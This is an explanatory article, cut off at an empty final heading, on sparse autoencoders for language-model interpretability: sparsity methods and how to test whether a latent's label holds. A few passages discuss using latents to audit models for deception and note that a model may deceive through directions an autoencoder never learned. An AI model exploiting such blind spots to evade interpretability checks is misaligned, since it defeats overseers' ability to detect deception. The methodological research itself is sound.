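# Sparsity targets in sparse autoencoders and how to verify that their features are interpretable

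## What sparse autoencoders do and what a feature claim asserts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the long list of numbers that the larger network holds at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few fixed patterns, chosen from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept that a person could name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. They turned to SAEs because individual neurons, the obvious units of a network, rarely mean one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

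Anyone who trains an SAE has to decide how few patterns each sum may use, and that decision changes which patterns the SAE learns. Checking whether people have named the patterns correctly is a separate and harder problem.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) traces the mathematics of sparse autoencoders to sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field described in 1997. The 2023 paper and one by Bricken and colleagues brought the method to wide notice among language-model researchers that autumn. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method from very small networks to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

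### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

SAEs rest on a conjecture about that space, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, and how strongly the concept is present as the distance along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form that most SAE work still assumes. If several concepts are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then the activation is

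x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a concept's direction and b is a constant offset. The strengths may depend on the text in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. One reason to expect this is that networks consist largely of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step.

The linear representation hypothesis is false in its strongest form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and other models place the numbers they are adding on a spiral. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of support, but almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a concept is a direction to specify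 the model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

Whether researchers find a feature can depend on how they define it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were right only 62–75% of the time when they labeled stones as black or white, but accuracy reached 99% when they labeled them as "my stone" or "your stone". The network did represent the board linearly, but not in the black-and-white terms the researchers tried first.

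### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap, and that this works because only a few concepts are present at a time.

For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if French text has the direction (1, 0), computer code (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. Multiplying an activation by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a reading of that concept's strength. A French passage with no code or cookery gives the activation (1, 0), so the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two. Those two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, which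 replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves only the reading for French.

A French recipe is a harder case. The arrows for French and cookery add up to (0.5, −0.87), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the right concepts show up at half their strength. If all three concepts are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so none of the concepts can be read from it.

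Networks can learn arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of model with equally important features and finds an intermediate regime in which directions already overlap but some features are still unrepresented.

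Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k out of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one back linearly to within a fixed error. Doubling m therefore barely increases the number of dimensions needed, while doubling k roughly quadruples it. With unrestricted decoding, the number grows only like k log(m/k), so features can be stored linearly in an activation without being linearly readable. The theorem shows how many features can fit, but it isn't evidence about what any trained model stores.

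### The autoencoder

An SAE has to find the directions and the strengths together, from activations alone. It does so in two steps, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write in the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x into a longer list z, with one entry for each hidden unit, or latent. Each latent has its own row of weights in W_enc, which determines what it responds to, and its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. A latent's row and column can point in different directions. Garg and colleagues show that a good direction for reading a concept has to be at right angles to the directions of the other concepts, which may tilt it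 away from the concept's own direction.

Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, weighted by λ, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Other penalties and hard caps have the same effect. Neither term depends on what the latents mean or on what the larger network later does with the activation, so if the latents are interpretable, that is a by-product of sparsity.

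The French example can be written as an SAE with three latents, where the three directions are both the encoder rows and the decoder columns. The encoder biases are −0.1, there is no decoder bias, and λ = 0.1. For a slightly noisy French passage with activation (0.9, 0.2), the French latent is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The code and cookery latents are −0.38 and −0.72 before the ReLU, which sets both to zero. The reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The table also includes the French recipe.

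| Input | Activation | Latents (French, code, cookery) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French passage | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| French recipe | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | (0.2, −0.35) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

### The usual measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active per input position. It is 1.5 in the table. For the 4,096-dimensional activations of Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs with about 64,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100, so at most about one latent in 650 is active at any position. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per position.

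Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. If the mean activation in the toy example is zero, the explained variance across its two inputs is 1 − 0.41/1.85, or 78%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

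High explained variance can hide poor reconstruction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it. Explained variance also doesn't track how well the language model runs on the reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Explained variance was nearly the same for both, but the language model generally predicted text better when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from the less sparse SAEs, those with a target of 160.

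Even a perfect score would not show that an SAE's latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time, which would make it effectively a lookup table.

Sparse probing tests meaning more directly, because it starts from a concept that people have labelled, such as the sentiment of a review. The tester finds the k latents whose average strength differs most between examples with the concept and examples without it, then trains a linear classifier on only those latents. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent separates the two groups well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives language and profession as typical test concepts. The method cannot assess a latent whose concept has not been labelled.

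### Latents and features

Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's units "features". So does *Position* (2025), an essay on using SAEs for discovery, which uses "concept" for the meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use "feature" for a concept the network operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open collection of SAEs, also say "latent" to avoid confusion, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction. The distinction matters because a latent can fail to correspond to any feature, and a feature can lack a corresponding latent.

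A network can have features that the SAE has no latents for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. So even if an auditor finds that no deception latent fired, the network may still represent deception along a direction that the SAE never learned.

An SAE can also have a latent that matches no feature. The toy network has concepts of French and cookery, but no separate concept of French recipes. A fourth latent pointing along (0.5, −0.87) and firing alone at 0.9 would rebuild the French recipe at a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.44 in the table. If French recipes are common enough, training favours that latent. A person reading its top examples would find it very clear and would wrongly conclude that the network has a separate concept of French recipes.

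### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose a developer reports that a certain latent "is a deception feature". The phrase bundles at least four claims, which later sections test one by one:

- **Precision:** when the latent fires, deception is present.
- **Recall:** when deception is present, the latent fires.
- **Use:** the network's later computation depends on the latent's direction, in a way that fits the label.
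- **Recurrence:** another training run would find the same latent again.

Bricken and colleagues checked all four for a latent they labelled "Arabic script", an easy case because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so the label's precision depends on the activation threshold that counts as firing. Recall was less consistent. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

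To test whether the network uses the latent, the team set it to zero, and the network's predictions of Arabic text got worse. To test whether the feature recurs in other networks, they trained a second network from a different random initialization, trained a separate SAE on it, and found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's.

That is about as good as the evidence gets, and the authors say they chose the case because it was easy to analyse. Ordinary latents do worse, at least on recurrence. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Evidence of recall is often missing. Templeton and colleagues, who worked with more abstract concepts, set out to establish precision and influence on behaviour, but say they had trouble measuring recall because it is hard to gather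 an unbiased sample of text that contains the concept.

One of these claims can be true of a latent when the others are false. A latent that fires only on confessions in detective novels would have high precision for "deception" but very low recall, so a detector built on it would miss nearly all deception. A latent that fires on every lie and on half of all ordinary apologies would have the opposite problem, high recall with low precision.

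Unlike "Arabic script", "deception" can also refer to several different concepts. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to lying and deception, caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent that fires whenever a character in a story lies could pass all four tests under the label "text about deception" without showing whether the model was deceiving its user.

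## Ways of making the autoencoder sparse

The number of active latents, L0, is hard to train on directly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. But a count changes only in whole steps, so a tiny change to a weight almost always leaves it unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Researchers have found several ways around this, which differ in whether they distort how strongly the latents fire and in how much control they give over L0.

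### The L1 penalty

The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, the term λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) in the standard loss. It penalizes the total strength of the latents instead of the number that are active. This total changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

It also makes the latents report the wrong strength. Suppose an activation contains a single concept with strength x, and one latent already has the right direction. Training then picks the latent's strength a to minimize

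(x − a)² + λ|a|

For positive a, the derivative is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. With x = 3 and λ = 1, the latent settles at 2.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, compared with 3 at the correct value of a = 3, so minimizing the loss makes the latent too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) derives the same constant shortfall and points out that features weaker than the shortfall disappear.

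A penalty on the count, or L0 penalty, would not do this. The SAE would pay λ for using the latent at all, whatever its strength. Its best options would be a = x, at a cost of λ, and a = 0, at a cost of x². It would therefore report x exactly if x² is more than λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, the two penalties give:

| True strength | Latent under L1 | Latent under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
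| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

The L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of active latents. The penalty is the same for one latent at strength 2 as for twenty at 0.1. The number of active latents depends on how many concepts in the data have strengths above λ/2. If an activation contains three concepts at right angles, with strengths 3, 2 and 0.4, then λ = 1 leaves two latents active. In a layer where everything is twice as large, the strengths are 6, 4 and 0.8, and the same λ leaves three active. Wright and Sharkey used one coefficient for every layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and got roughly 13 to 80 active latents per token. Anyone who wants a particular L0 has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and keep the one with the closest L0.

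An SAE can also halve the L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by halving all its latents and doubling the length of its decoder columns, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) still uses the L1 penalty with this constraint, training one SAE for each attention head it studies.

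### Gated SAEs

Scaling the latents back up after training does not fully undo the damage, because the L1 penalty may also have led the SAE to learn worse directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the observation that an encoder has two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong they are. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty, so they gave each job its own part of the encoder:

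g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

z = 1[g > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first line computes a gate score g for each latent. In the second, 1[g > 0] is 1 for latents with a positive score and 0 for the rest, so the gate switches latents on and off without affecting how strongly they activate.

The on-off step has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty acts on the positive gate scores instead. Something has to stop those scores from simply falling to zero, and the loss has a third term for that purpose:

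‖x − x̂‖² + λ ΣReLU(g) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖²

The last term runs the gate scores through a frozen copy of the decoder and penalizes the error in the resulting reconstruction. The gate scores still shrink, but the autoencoder doesn't use them as feature strengths. Each training step takes about 50% more computation than for an ordinary SAE of the same width.

On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated SAEs showed almost no systematic shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. As with ordinary SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could control L0 only indirectly, by varying λ and measuring the result.

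### TopK and BatchTopK

A blunter approach is to skip the penalty and impose a cap. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted an encoder that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with no penalty on activation strength, so this source of shrinkage is gone. The trainer sets L0 by choosing k. The team at OpenAI used the method to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The number of active latents can fall below k. Delisle and Tan, whose default is k = 64, apply a ReLU before the cut, so an input with only 60 positive entries would have 60 active latents. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest entries are almost always positive, so this rarely matters in practice.

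A latent that is never among the k largest activations gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out responding to its own decoder direction, and by adding a small loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Dead latents also occur in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In one such SAE, trained by Templeton and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were live.

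TopK's weakness is that it allots the same number of latents to every input, even though some activations contain a lot of information and others very little. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the cap to the whole training batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest entries, wherever in the batch they fall.

Suppose a batch contains one simple and one complex input, with k = 2. If the latents' directions are at right angles and the encoder computes each strength correctly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the entries the SAE drops.

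| | Entries before the cut | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple input | 5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5, 0.3 | 5 |
| Complex input | 4, 3, 2.5, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2.5 |
| Total squared error | | 10.30 | 4.14 |

Both methods use four latents in total, but TopK keeps an entry of 0.3 and drops one of 2.5. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimization. TopK constrains each input separately, so each input has its own penalty for one more active latent, whereas BatchTopK has a single penalty for the whole batch.

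In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came from the special token that marks the start of a text, where the activation doesn't yet contain much information. With the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. The researchers did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were as interpretable as TopK's, but they expected them to be because the two architectures are so similar.

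During BatchTopK training, whether a latent fires on one text depends on which other texts are in the batch. That would be unacceptable for analysing a single prompt, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the cap with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest surviving entry in a batch (2.5 in the example) averaged over many batches. Any latent above the threshold then fires, however many there are. The L0 will be close to k on text like the training data but can differ on other text, so an L0 quoted for a BatchTopK SAE depends on the text used to measure it as well as on the SAE.

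BatchTopK is now a common choice. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), for example, uses it with k = 80 on Qwen3-8B. Among newer variants, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the cap with sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into weights, many of them exactly zero. The number of active latents then depends on the input, and there is no k to choose. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which studies vision models, keeps TopK but adds sparsity penalties on the latents before the TopK step.

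### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

The threshold that BatchTopK uses after training is the same for every latent. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each one:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains JumpReLU's advantage over a plain ReLU with a latent that picks up some interference. Suppose the latent reads 3 when its concept is present and up to 0.4 when it is absent. A ReLU SAE can remove the false readings by lowering the latent's bias by 0.5, but that also reduces the true reading to 2.5. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the false readings and keeps the true reading at 3. Gated SAEs can do the same. If the rows of W_gate and W_mag differ only in length, a gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, and only the training differs.

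The JumpReLU loss penalizes the count itself:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. This brings back the original difficulty. For any single input, moving θ slightly usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all the data, however, the loss does change smoothly with θ, because there are always some inputs on which the latent is just above or below its threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of this average loss for latent i is

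(E[Iᵢ | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the latent's value before the threshold is applied, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of inputs for which zᵢ is right at the threshold θᵢ. Iᵢ = 2θᵢdᵢ·(x − x̂) is how much a borderline firing reduces the reconstruction error. Raising the threshold slightly removes these firings, and each removal lowers the sparsity penalty by λ but raises the reconstruction error by Iᵢ. Training therefore raises the threshold when λ is larger than Iᵢ and lowers it when λ is smaller.

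With a single latent, dropping a latent of strength θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the gradient is (θ² − λ)p(θ). It is zero at θ = √λ, which matches the earlier rule of keeping x if x² exceeds λ.

To estimate the gradient from a batch, the method uses only inputs where the latent's value falls within a narrow window around its threshold. This is a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the real step function, but the gradient calculation replaces the step's slope with a made-up one that is nonzero only inside the window. If the window is too narrow, few inputs fall in it and the estimate is noisy; if it is too wide, the estimate is biased. The method uses a width of 0.001 on activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reconstruct the input, as they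 are under TopK.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated ones at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. The comparison with BatchTopK is mixed. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better on GPT-2 Small by every measure they used. BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error on Gemma 2 2B, but at k = 32 and k = 64 the language model predicted text better from the JumpReLU reconstructions.

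JumpReLU SAEs can be hard to train. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original recipe took about 2 billion tokens, and that for roughly the first billion, raising λ seemed to have no effect on L0. Its author had much better results with a recipe that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, had published in January of that year. That version lets the made-up slopes train all the weights, adds a small loss that keeps silent latents from dying, and raises λ gradually over the whole of training. It also replaces the count with

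λ Σ tanh(4 · |zᵢ| · ‖dᵢ‖)

With decoder columns of length 1, the penalty is 0.38λ for a latent at strength 0.1, 0.999λ at strength 1, and practically λ at any greater strength. The penalty therefore approximately counts strong latents and hardly shrinks them, but it still increases with strength for weak ones.

### Latents that fire too often

Controlling L0 doesn't determine how firing is distributed among the latents. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so an SAE with 1,000 latents has an L0 of 10 if each fires on 1% of tokens, and about 10 if five fire on every token and the other 995 fire on 0.5%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, and that much the same is true of TopK.

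In *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Even so small a share can matter for sparsity, since 0.06% is 79 latents, and if each fired on 10% of tokens, about eight would be active on the average token. Anthropic had already noticed in 2024 that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce very frequent latents.

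Smith and colleagues added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. If p is the frequency and p₀ is a scale the trainer chooses, the penalty on a latent is roughly proportional to p + p²/p₀. With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is a tenth larger than the plain L0 penalty for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, and six times as large for one that fires on half of all tokens. The added term removed most of the frequent latents and reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

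It is less clear whether the penalty made the SAEs better, and the team had doubts. The penalty may merely split one obscure frequent latent into several obscure rarer ones, or it may remove something that the language model really represents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* partly supports the second worry. It finds that most of the frequent latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different frequent latents, but those latents span the same subspace each time, which is hard to explain if they are only artifacts of training.

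### Aiming at a target: Gemma Scope 2

With a plain L0 penalty, L0 still depends on λ and the data. *Jumping Ahead* therefore also tried a penalty that is smallest when the number of active latents, n, equals a chosen target L*:

λ(n/L* − 1)²

SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 9B came close to their sparsity targets and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the plain penalty.

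Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, applies the idea on a large scale. Its SAEs cover every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues write the penalty as

λ(2/L*)(n − L*)²

They explain that the factor 2/L* makes the gradient roughly equal to that of the plain L0 penalty when n is about twice the target. The printed formula does not bear this out. Its derivative with respect to n is

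4λ(n/L* − 1)

which is 4λ at n = 2L*, while the derivative of the plain penalty λn is λ everywhere. The two are equal at n = 1.25L*. A factor of 1/(2L*) would give a derivative of λ(n/L* − 1), which is exactly λ at twice the target, so the likeliest explanation is a misprint. For a target of 50, the derivatives are:

| Active latents | Plain L0 penalty | Quadratic, as printed | Quadratic, with 1/(2L*) |
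|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | λ | −2λ | −0.5λ |
| 50 | λ | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | λ | 2λ | 0.5λ |
| 100 | λ | 4λ | λ |

The discrepancy does not move the penalty's minimum, but using the printed formula with a λ tuned for the plain penalty makes the pull four times as strong as intended at twice the target.

With either factor, the pull depends only on the ratio of n to the target. With the older formula, it also depends on the target itself. The derivative at twice the target is 2λ/L*, which is 0.2λ for a target of 10 and 0.013λ for a target of 150, so the same λ gives a pull 15 times weaker on the less sparse SAE.

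The printed formula also defines n as the count for a single input, which matters more for what the SAE learns. Suppose half the inputs use 20 latents and half use 80, with a target of 50. The average count is on target, but each input is off by 30, and the average penalty is 36λ. The penalty would then push every input towards using the same number of latents, a constraint that BatchTopK was meant to remove. If n were the average over a batch, the penalty would be zero. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) explicitly puts the average inside the square. McDougall and colleagues say they aim for a specific expected sparsity, which fits the average better than the formula they print.

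The training recipe includes a second penalty on latents that fire too often. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

For each layer, the release has SAEs with targets of 10 and 100. For four selected layers of each model, it has a finer range of widths, from about 16,000 latents to a million, and targets of 10, 50 and 150. The model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model groups the SAEs by L0 into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150). In it, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend medium SAEs with a width of 64,000 or 256,000 for most tasks, but they add that the best choice may depend on the use and suggest browsing the latents that each setting produces. This is practical advice from people who have looked at many SAEs, not a claim that the language model has 30 to 60 features active at a time.

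### One SAE for several budgets

Releasing SAEs at several sparsity targets means training each one separately, and their latents need not correspond. Training one SAE with a large k and lowering k afterwards works badly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) reports that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 128 reconstruct worse at k = 64 or 32 than SAEs trained at those values, and that many of their latents almost stop firing.

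Their alternative, HierarchicalTopK, trains for every budget at once. Let x̂ⱼ be the reconstruction from only the j strongest latents. The loss is the average error over all budgets up to k:

(1/k)(‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²)

For the complex input in the earlier table, with entries 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, the errors for budgets of one to four latents are 19.25, 10.25, 4 and 0. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 4 trains only on the last of these, so its training doesn't reward making the strongest latent useful without the other three. HierarchicalTopK trains on the average of all four errors, 8.375. This rewards putting as much of the activation as possible into the first latent, then the second, and so on. Matryoshka training, which the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use, is related but nests parts of the dictionary instead of the active latents.

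The team trained one such SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and budgets up to 128. The SAE explained at least as much variance as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. It took hardly any longer to train than a single TopK SAE, because the software can add up the partial reconstructions as it goes. Computing the error for only every eighth budget worked just as well.

HierarchicalTopK also improved interpretability, at least as scored by a language model. SAEs trained separately with TopK or BatchTopK scored lower at an L0 of 128 than at 32, while the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at both. A user could therefore start with the few strongest latents and add more for a fuller reconstruction, without changing dictionaries.

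HierarchicalTopK is flexible only up to the largest budget used in training. Beyond 128 latents, BatchTopK kept improving and HierarchicalTopK did less well. The results come from a single language model, and no human raters judged the latents.

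## Whether there is a correct number of active latents

Most work on SAEs treats L0 as something users can choose to suit their needs, on the view that fewer active latents are easier to read and more of them give a more faithful reconstruction. A paper that introduces a new kind of SAE usually plots reconstruction error against L0, and counts the SAE as an improvement if its error is lower at the same L0.

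In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that users cannot freely choose the number of active latents, because each layer has some average number of features present per token and an SAE set to a different number learns the wrong directions. They also think most SAEs in use are set to too low a number. If they are right, many of the latents researchers have labelled are mixtures of several concepts.

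The paper assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, as the linear representation hypothesis says, and that a definite number of those directions is present on average, which it calls the true L0. It offers evidence for the other two premises of its argument. The first is that an SAE with an L0 below the true L0 gets a better reconstruction by mixing correlated features than by keeping them apart. The second is that this mixing leaves traces in the decoder, so researchers can detect it without knowing the true features.

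### Why a tight budget rewards mixing

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, first described this kind of mixing in SAEs with too few latents. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features at right angles. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs. The second appeared only alongside the first, in a fifth of those cases. The latent tilted towards the second feature, when ideally it would have learned only the first. Its similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the latent tilted away from the second.

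They call this feature hedging and attribute it to the squared error, which is lower when both features are slightly wrong than when one is exactly right and the other is missing. Raising the L1 penalty helped only when the features were weakly and positively correlated and each could appear alone.

A cap on active latents has the same effect even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through a case with two features, two latents and a limit of one active latent per input. Suppose the features are "animal" and "bird", at right angles and each with strength 1. 40% of inputs contain "animal" alone, 40% contain both, and 20% contain neither. The true L0 is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. An SAE with the correct latents has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. Tilting the "animal" latent towards "bird", in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, reduces the average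 error by more than half. A third pair of latents, which the paper doesn't consider, removes it completely:

| Directions of the two latents | Error on "animal" alone | Error on both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal; bird | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 animal + 0.4 bird; bird | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| animal; animal + bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the "animal" latent never fires on birds because the other latent already includes its direction, an effect called feature absorption.

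The paper's more general theorem covers any number of features at right angles. It concerns a TopK SAE without biases, in which each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same. Suppose that on some inputs latent i fires while another feature, j, is present but crowded out by the cap. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε then changes the average error at the rate

−2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

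where A is the event just described and the m's are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative because the tilt recovers some of the missing feature, a gain proportional to ε, while the harm it does on other inputs is proportional only to ε². The correct SAE is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

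The theorem doesn't quite match the claim about the true L0. It applies when some input has more than k features, whereas the true L0 is an average over inputs. If five features each occur independently in 40% of inputs, the average is 2, but 32% of inputs have three or more. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would have to drop at least one feature from each of those inputs, so the theorem predicts mixing even at the true L0. BatchTopK largely avoids this by moving unused latents from simple inputs to complex ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their experiments on BatchTopK and JumpReLU and expect the BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK, but their theorem suggests that TopK needs a higher k.

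The theorem also predicts that a latent will tilt towards any feature it occurs with, whether or not the two are correlated. In the experiments, latents did not tilt towards uncorrelated features, and they tilted away from negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the direction reverses for negative correlations, but the formula can't change sign, since both strengths are positive. The most likely explanation is the bias, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. Tilting then helps only if the latent tracks when that feature is above or below its average, so the tilt follows the correlation. The 2025 experiments fit this explanation. When the two features were independent, the single latent learned the first one correctly, and the decoder bias picked up the second at a strength of 0.2, exactly its frequency.

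### The toy experiments

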